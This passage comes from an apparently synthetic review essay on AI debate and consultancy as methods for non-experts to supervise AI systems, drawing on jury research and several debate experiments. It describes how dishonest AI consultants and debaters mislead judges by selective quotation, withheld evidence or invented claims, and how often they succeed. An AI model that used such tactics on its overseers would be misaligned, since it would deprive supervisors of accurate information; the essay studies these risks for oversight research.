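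| The same, plus the flaws in the bad experiment | 4.52, 5.07 | 4.45, 3.52 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally at first, but after discussion they rated the sound expert about 1.5 points higher. Their trust in the sound expert rose and their trust in the other fell, which suggests they were telling the two apart rather than becoming more skeptical of both. Among jurors who had not heard about the flaws, the difference after discussion was only 0.4 points.

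Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the sound experiment. The others chose the opposite verdict or could not agree within half an hour, although individual jurors leaned towards the right verdict on average. The cross-examination also made the task easier than a debate would. Nobody attacked the content of the sound experiment, so any flaws jurors heard about were on one side only. A debater defending the wrong answer would have claimed that the sound experiment was flawed too, and the judge would have to work out which criticism was true.

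### Hindsight and professional judges

Negligence cases require jurors to ignore something that they all know, which is that an accident happened. American courts often use a formula that Learned Hand set out as a judge in 1947. A defendant was careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the loss the accident would cause. If a precaution costs $100,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it was careless to go without it only if the chance of an accident was above 10%. Jurors must use the chance as it looked beforehand, and the hindsight bias found by Fischhoff suggests that they will overestimate it.

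Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether knowing an outcome changes how people judge an earlier decision. Each of 76 Stanford students heard a half-hour recording about a drawbridge. Some heard a planning hearing on whether a city should pay an operator to watch for floods in winter. Others heard a trial with the same background evidence, held after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students who heard the planning hearing thought the city should hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who knew about the flood thought it should have done so.

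In a third version of the recording, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways events could have turned out. The instruction made no significant difference. With only about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though other attempts to remove hindsight bias have also had limited success.

Professional judges are also prone to errors of judgment, even though they decide cases for a living. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment with 84 German judges, all with at least a year of trial experience, in which knowing the outcome affected their decisions. *Inside the Judicial Mind* tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for five kinds of error, including hindsight bias and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. All five affected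 their decisions, though the judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of them. One of those two was the inverse fallacy, the confusion behind the prosecutor's mistake about DNA.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, explain such results with an "intuitive-override" model, in which trial judges usually decide by intuition and sometimes correct the decision by deliberate reasoning. Their evidence includes general reasoning problems and legal cases involving anchoring, statistics and hindsight. They suggest giving judges more time, having them write out their reasons, and providing checklists, training and feedback. Their experiments support the model more directly than these remedies. The experiments also suggest that experience in judging is no substitute for expertise in the subject, so employing professional debate judges may not solve the problem.

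People find it hard to ignore information even when they know it is irrelevant. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that trial judges struggled to disregard information that the law required them to ignore. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes a study from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Jurors whom the judge told to disregard the insurance awarded more money than jurors who heard about it without objection. A later meta-analysis found that jurors who hear inadmissible evidence are more likely to convict, even when the defence objects. A claim may similarly keep influencing a debate judge after the other debater has refuted it.

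### Which court remedies help

The mock trial about mitochondrial DNA also tested several ways to help jurors. Some could take notes, some could ask the experts questions, some received a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, and others had a checklist to guide their decision. According to Hans, the notebooks and checklists improved understanding the most. Note-taking and questions often help in other studies but made no difference here, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour and had only two experts. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) reports that after deliberation, jurors who had both notes and a notebook understood more than those who had only notes.

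A judge who reads a transcript already has much of what these notebooks provide. The checklist may be more useful because it shows jurors which questions to answer, whereas a juror with a blank page must already know what is worth writing down.

When jurors can ask questions, lawyers and experts can learn what the jury has not understood, even if the jurors' test scores don't improve. The filmed Arizona juries made good use of this opportunity. But the expert who answers is still working for one side, and jurors who don't recognise a methodological flaw are unlikely to ask about it.

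Deliberation seems to help in some conditions. In the DNA study, jurors with less education understood the evidence less well at first and gained the most from discussing it. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, discussion improved jurors' accuracy when the cross-examination had exposed the flaws in the bad experiment. When the cross-examination had covered only the expert's credentials, fees and past testimony, jurors who do not enjoy thinking hard became slightly less accurate after discussion, though this decline was only marginally significant.

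Jurors can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. About 80% of the comments about experts in those discussions concerned the content of the testimony, but juries that talked relatively more about credentials, fees and similar matters were more likely to choose the correct verdict. Salerno and colleagues found that such remarks helped jurors who already favoured the sound expert persuade the others. The evidence is weak, with only 32 juries and a result that barely reaches statistical significance. But it suggests that discussion can spread a correct conclusion without the understanding behind it, which is relevant to using panels of people to judge AI debates.

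Experiments on hindsight and inadmissible evidence show that merely telling jurors to ignore something or beware of a bias often fails. Teaching them about the subject is more promising. Hans describes a small study in which an official video about patents greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video presented the patent office's point of view and might bias jurors. Anyone writing a tutorial for a debate judge will also have to decide what counts as neutral background, and the debaters may disagree about it.

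Courts could also choose jurors with more education or relevant training. England and the United States used such special juries for many years. Educated jurors understand scientific evidence better, but they may also be better at interpreting it to suit their own views. In one study Hans cites, people with more scientific knowledge were more biased when assessing information about climate change. Hans therefore favours juries whose members have varied backgrounds, which tend to have better discussions and remember the facts more accurately.

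Another reform is for the court to appoint its own expert, so that neither side chooses the witness. This removes an obvious source of bias, but jurors still can't check what the expert says, and they may stop trying if they assume that a neutral expert must be right. The equivalent in AI supervision would be a third model with no side to defend. If it had the same training as the debaters, it might make the same mistakes.

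Diamond suggests scheduling opposing experts one after the other, because in long trials they may otherwise testify days or weeks apart. Some courts go further and have them testify together, so that each can answer the other directly. Making comparison easier seems sensible, because people in the neuroscience experiments were generally good at choosing the better explanation when they compared them side by side. But mock trials already present the two experts close together, and Levett and Kovera's jurors still came to doubt both. The visual demonstration succeeded by showing jurors step by step how a flaw affected the conclusion, which having the experts appear together does not do.

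### Where the parallel with AI debate fails

When a jury decides a technical question, such as whether Roundup caused someone's cancer, usually nobody ever finds out whether it was right. Researchers instead compare juries with trial judges or ask whether a verdict seems defensible. Centuries of cross-examination therefore provide little evidence that it leads non-experts to the truth about technical questions. Debate researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

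Courts also have rules about which experts may testify. Under *Daubert*, a trial judge considers whether anyone could test the expert's theory, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted the work. Debate has no comparable filter, and when the experimenters assign the sides, one debater always defends a wrong answer, however weak the case for it. Jurors should therefore hear fewer bad arguments than debate judges do. The difference may be smaller than one would expect from the rules, though, because the trial judges in Kovera's experiments readily admitted testimony about flawed research.

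An expert who lies under oath can go to prison for perjury, and one caught exaggerating may never work as a witness again. These risks don't stop experts from favouring the side that pays them, but they discourage experts from inventing evidence. In most experiments on jurors, the experts don't invent evidence either. The weaker expert in the trial by Salerno and colleagues accurately described a bad experiment, so attentive jurors could find its flaws in his testimony. A debater defending the same conclusion could invent a control group, and the judge wouldn't be able to notice the flaw without checking the original study or hearing the opponent expose the lie.

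## Debate and consultancy when the judge cannot see the evidence

Researchers testing AI debate have mostly limited how much a debater can invent by asking questions about long stories and using software to verify quotations from them. A debater can still pick misleading quotations or misdescribe the plot.

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each text contains more evidence than fits in a debate. The questions were tested on people who had 45 seconds to skim the text and on people who could read it without a time limit. Debate researchers keep two of the four possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one that readers found tempting.

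Julian Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, why a story became the usual test. Researchers want to know whether non-experts who supervise an AI system through debate can be as accurate as experts, but repeatable tests of this are hard to design. People who have read a story therefore stand in for the experts, and people who haven't read it stand in for the non-experts.

### Judges who could skim the story

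In the earliest of these experiments, judges had some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, since incorrect answers are harder to defend.

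The 194 judges, recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site, had 90 seconds to look at the story and anything else the researchers provided. They earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if they were right. On about half the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and extracts, and 71.7% with the story, extracts and arguments. The pattern was similar on the other questions, so the extracts helped but the arguments did not. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading, and this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

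The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had exposed the false ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether rebuttals would help by hiring professional writers to answer the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot and had five minutes for each judgement. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. None of these differences was statistically significant. The arguments also did not help when the researchers changed the payments so that judges earned most by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

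Poor writing probably does not explain the result. When the researchers rated the arguments for four stories, both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But the exchange always ended with the counter-arguments, so a writer could put a false claim in one and know that nobody would reply.

### A hidden story and skilled debaters

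Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, and let the judge ask questions and decide when the debate ended. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. They took turns as debaters and judges.

Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters agreed when to stop. These often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their argument, which the researchers describe as a possible example of the curse of knowledge. Some judges had also misunderstood something basic, and nobody had corrected them.

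In a debate about a spy story, *The Cool War*, the judge's questions showed the honest debater what needed explaining. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and quoted a report that two Cubans had been arrested with a cache of small arms and blamed "a fat little Russian". The judge objected that this evidence did not mention arms, asked whether the Russian was Pashkov, and leaned 70% towards the wrong answer. The debater pointed out that the quotation did mention arms, and said the sale had seemed too obvious to need proof. Two rounds later, after reading that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. Another judge, who heard only a consultant defending the wrong answer, did not get it right. Michael and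 colleagues picked this example to show the contrast, so it may not be typical.

They ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters or consultants.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
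| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped judgements by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. An error of 0.11 means confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Judges were better calibrated in human debates than in human consultancies, but they were still overconfident in debates when they were at least 95% sure, as they were right 88% of the time.

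Judges also lost many points for confident mistakes. Only judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score for answering 50% immediately. Judges in human consultancies chose correctly three-quarters of the time but still scored worse, because they lost points for using more rounds and because being 99% sure of a wrong answer lost them 6.6 points.

The ten-point difference between human debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers also did not always assign sessions to the two protocols at random. They added consultancy in June, when participants were already used to debates, so some of the difference may come from practice.

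Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted about a third as much text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

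### Language models chosen for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more convincing without training them. In their main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. A copy of the model that had not read the story then estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the software used the version with the highest estimate. This selection did not depend on which answer was true.

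Every debate had three rounds, and the two debaters wrote their arguments of up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants could again write twice as much. The software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They did not select for accuracy, because that would have required knowing the correct answers, which real supervisors would not know. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The whole project took more than a thousand hours of judges' time.

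Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People given only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, although on a different set of 24 questions. Debate judges were also better calibrated, and tended to be underconfident. In the debates without judge questions, discarding every judgement below 75% confidence left 65% of the judgements, and 94% of those were correct. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and handle the other questions another way.

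Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment between rounds of a debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because comments let a judge direct the debaters to whatever is unclear. Michael and colleagues had found silent judges a problem, but their silent debates also had no fixed length. The three compulsory rounds in Khan and colleagues' debates may have been enough to clear up most misunderstandings.

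Combining several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that many mistakes varied from one judgement to the next. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether the variation came from the judges or from the debates they read.

### Where the judges went wrong

Both research teams reviewed the sessions in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per session. Michael and colleagues analysed only human debates and consultancies, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies judging by their percentages. Khan and colleagues analysed 161 wrong judgements.

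| Cause of the wrong judgement | Michael: debate | Michael: consultancy | Khan: debate | Khan: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
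| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |

In consultancy, the main problem was evidence that the judge never saw. Consultants could quote passages that seemed to support a false answer and leave out the ones that contradicted it. When a judge asked for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none, and an honest consultant would say the same if it were true. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned to ask for the sentences around a quotation, or for long extracts from the beginning and end of the story, but this took more rounds and often failed.

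Debate judges more often had useful evidence or could have obtained it. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases. The judge in the debate about *The Cool War* would have been wrong if it had ended after the first round.

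The 38% in which a judge missed a "clear argument" is harder to interpret. The researchers who applied that label already knew the correct answer, and hindsight may have made the argument look clearer than it was. In *The Cool War*, the quotation included the words "small arms" but did not say that the fat little Russian is Pashkov, which the honest debater explained only after the judge asked. A researcher might still reasonably have blamed the judge for overlooking those words. Fischhoff's students likewise gave more weight to a remark about British caution once they believed that the British had won.

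This explanation is an inference, since neither team tested whether hindsight affected its labels. One test would be to show the same transcripts to people who do not know the answers and ask them to mark the most important evidence. If most of them noticed the argument the original judge missed, the judge was probably careless, but if they also missed it, the debater should have explained it better. The label "honest side used its evidence poorly" has the same weakness, because a decisive quotation is easier to find once you know what it has to prove. The number of rounds before a judge stopped is recorded directly, so it does not depend on anyone's sense of what was clear.

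### Why only the later experiments found a benefit

Michael and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Parrish and colleagues to three changes. In their study, judges could not read the story, judges could ask questions, and debaters always had to expect another round in which an opponent might expose a false claim. The two studies also differed in the debaters' experience and in how judges were chosen. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so the explanation rests on comparing studies that differ in several ways.

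Hiding the story was probably the most important change. Judges who could skim it were right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments, and reading arguments left them less time for the story. Khan and colleagues' judges were right only 60% of the time without arguments, and had nothing else to read. When Khan and colleagues tried debates on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, with a model as judge and nothing hidden from it, debate usually did worse than letting the judge answer alone. They suggest that a judge who already knows something about a question can ignore the debate.

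The evidence for longer debates is weaker. Human debates in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 2.7 rounds, slightly more than the two turns that had failed to help. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. The possibility of another round may discourage lying even in a debate that ends early, but nobody has tested this separately with these stories.

Debaters' skill does seem to matter. Khan and colleagues' human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, and GPT-4's repeated quotations probably weakened the AI debates that Michael and colleagues ran. But choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments cannot fully explain Khan and colleagues' success with AI debaters, because debate also did better than consultancy in their first trial with human judges, which used an ordinary version of GPT-4 without that selection. They also told debaters that repeating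 a quotation gained them nothing, and they did not let judges stop early, either of which may have helped.

### What a verified quotation gives the judge

These judges faced an information gap, and verified quotations gave them the parts of the text that mattered. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story. Most readers need no special training to understand a few sentences of fiction about an invoice left in a stolen car.

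To measure how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues had a model judge read debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. The arguments made the judge easier to mislead, but Khan and colleagues included them in the main experiment because people find them more natural to read. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had also found that extracts helped their judges but arguments did not.

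Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, more than human debaters did, but their judges still made more mistakes, so the amount of quotation does not explain why debate did better than consultancy. In a debate, each side has a reason to find passages the other side would rather hide. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from bringing out missing evidence, which was the most common problem in consultancy.

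That benefit may not carry over to an expertise gap, where a judge can confirm that a quoted line is in a program without knowing whether the line is dangerous. There is some hint of this difficulty in the debates about stories. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

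Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Such evidence would let a judge check a result, though perhaps not whether it supports the conclusion.

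They also give practical reasons for using stories. A long story contains plenty of material that seems to support a false answer, whereas on many other questions their models often admitted that the answer they had to defend was wrong. A debate with such an admission is easy to judge and reveals little about how debate would work with a capable liar. This reason is sensible, but it means that the best-known positive results come from a setting that researchers chose partly because debate worked poorly elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues say the limit on what these judges can see is artificial.

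### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Most reports of debate's success compare it with consultancy, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) still uses this baseline. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, and had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time so that judges would start at 50% in both debate and consultancy.

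Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that comparing debate with consultancy is too easy a test. In their view, a win for debate shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing but of little use for finding the best protocol.

Letting the consultant choose its answer creates a different problem, because a judge can then be accurate without supervising the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. The judge would also believe a later model that lied.

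One proposed measure is how much better a model scores by telling the truth. If a judge gives the model's answer an 80% probability when it is true and 60% when it is false, the model's advantage from honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The measure does not depend on how often the model lies. It reflects what training would reward, since a model trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to do whatever earns the higher score.

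Their criticism of accuracy as a measure has less effect on the story experiments than it might seem. Let *h* be the share of judges who believe an honest consultant and *d* the share who believe a dishonest one. With each kind half the time,

accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *d*), so *h* − *d* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The same formula gives the difference between honest and dishonest debaters' chances of winning. Applied to Khan and colleagues' results, it gives honesty an advantage of 76 percentage points in debate and 56 in consultancy. A model rewarded for agreeing with a judge who had no help would be 20 points more likely to earn the reward by defending the truth. This calculation ignores the judges' confidence in their verdicts, but it ranks the three procedures in the same order as accuracy does.

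Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a version of the score with a maximum of 2, the advantage for honesty was about 1.4 in debate, 1.2 when the judge answered alone, and only 0.3 to 0.4 in consultancy. Consultancy was therefore worse than no help, whereas Khan and colleagues' human judges did better with a consultant than without one. This may be because GPT-4o-mini could solve many of the problems alone, so a dishonest consultant could talk it out of a correct answer. The human judges had never seen the story, so they were less likely to start with a correct answer.

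How easily a judge trusts a single speaker also affects the comparison. Michael mentions in the talk that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who believes the consultant regardless of the truth will be right half the time, and the model judge was right in 54% of consultancies. Debate looks good by comparison, but its advantage might be smaller with a more sceptical judge.

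Comparing debate with reading the story avoids some of these problems. Khan and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement that a protocol achieves:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy without help) / (accuracy after reading the story − accuracy without help).

Michael and colleagues' judges began close to 50%, and the researchers estimated that a person who had read the story would answer correctly about 92.5% of the time. Human debate achieved 34 of the 42.5 percentage points between these figures, or 80%, and consultancy achieved 56%. The estimate for readers is rough because it depends on debaters' opinions about which official answers were ambiguous or wrong. Still, 80% is a good result for judges who saw less than a twentieth of the text, and that figure does not depend on how weak consultancy is.

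The formula cannot show which part of debate helped. A judge in a debate hears both sides and hears them answer each other, while a judge in consultancy hears only one side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these two differences by adding "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this as the strongest of their baselines, and debate still did better. However, the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment was a language model. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tried double consultancy with human judges, so debate's ten-point advantage in their studies could come largely from the judge hearing a second side.

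## Debate and consultancy when the judge lacks expertise or already holds a view

The judges in the story experiments faced an information gap and had no opinion about stories they had never read. People who supervise AI systems will often face an expertise gap instead, for example on questions about surgery or contract law. They will usually also have an opinion about the question, or about how far to trust the model, before hearing any arguments.

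### When a person and a model together beat both

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

A reanalysis of the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who ended with the correct answer averaged 4.5 conversation turns, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong answer. Participants did best when they did not consult the model. They may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

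Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 75% of the others right. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%, even if the person never catches a mistake by examining what the model wrote. If the model alone scores 75%, the pair beats it by 7.5 points. This advantage shrinks as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't.

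The pattern does not show that questioning the model did harm, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear when participants answered questions about long stories they had too little time to read in full. Few of them could have known those answers already, so something other than prior knowledge must explain the gain there.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

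*Confirmation bias* reports an experiment using questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

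Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%. The overall figure also doesn't show that participants missed most of the model's mistakes. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly (37.5%). On the questions the model had got right, they must have been correct about 82% of the time.

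The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer this time, so the participant only had to agree. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, seemed to have clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer, or broke the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. By that count, they caught about a fifth of the model's mistakes by questioning it. An AI system that lied consistently would leave fewer contradictions to find.

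Half the participants had also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they began asking questions. This resembles a debate that ends after the opening statements. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which is not a reliable difference. But in an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with model judges, although in their experiments debate also made judges less accurate when the model was right.

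The arguments worsened participants' average Brier score, which was 0.376 with them and 0.329 without. The score measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Participants who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, which usually improved their scores. Suppose two judges each see four answers from a model, three of them correct. A judge who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has an average squared error of 0.19, while one who gives every answer 60% has an error of 0.21. The more trusting judge scores better overall but is further from the truth about the wrong answer, which is the one a supervisor most needs to notice.

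### Checking the model's answer online

These participants could not look anything up, and most spent only a few minutes on each question. In a larger experiment in the same paper, 106 freelancers each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received questions, generated by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

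The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for answers GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that the model's answers were useless, but the results suggest that a good researcher may do better without them.

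Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. One participant who could not understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for evidence against it and finding none. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the research finds nothing against the answer, their confidence should rise to 83%. But when it exposes a wrong answer, their confidence should fall to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. More generally, evidence should lower average confidence in wrong answers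 if people weigh it correctly. In the experiment the average rose, so participants must have given too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4.

Participants may have searched only for supporting evidence, but some may instead have searched fairly, failed to understand what they found, and deferred to the model because it was usually right. Both behaviors produce the same ratings. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for every correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

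Participants in this experiment knew which answer the model preferred. Assigning sides in a debate can hide this from the judge, but doesn't always. For example, if the question is whether a model is safe to use, the judge can guess what the model would answer and may start out inclined to believe the debater who defends that answer. The researchers call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest that other experiments reproduce it by showing judges the model's answer before the debate begins.

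Both models date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so deferring to them would give a better score than it did here. Deferring would also give people less reason to look for mistakes and less practice at finding them. Neither experiment tested a debate in which the two sides answer each other.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Judges can also have strong opinions about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about matters such as vaccines and masks, and half were sceptical. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one randomly assigned side in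 consultancies, citing sources in both. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.

| Judges' beliefs | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and about five points among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, which is why their difference was larger.

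Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended up correct 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed, the judge finished on the consultant's side. Agreement also did harm, since judges kept a wrong answer 81% of the time when the consultant defended it.

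Judges were also better calibrated after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancies, but they were overconfident in both when they were more than 80% sure.

The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether the judge would be wrong about a particular claim. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. A person who believes in masks might reject it because it sounds like criticism of masks, and a sceptic might accept it for the same reason. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions about a subject, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps people whose opinions lead them to the wrong answer.

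### Unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written so that a false belief about a subject would point to a wrong answer. The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion and molecules that mirror those found in living things. The five experiments included 507 people.

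In one example, a participant first says whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, then chooses between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded some exploratory research and lost interest after deciding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false account. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs.

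Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the accounts over three rounds. In each round, both wrote up to 100 words without seeing what the other was writing. In the first, one pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges could not ask questions or look anything up, and no software verified quotations for them. Their disadvantage was closer to a lack of information than a lack of expertise, because one fact about Concorde would settle the matter for anyone who could trust it. But unlike the judges in the story experiments, they had no way to confirm that fact.

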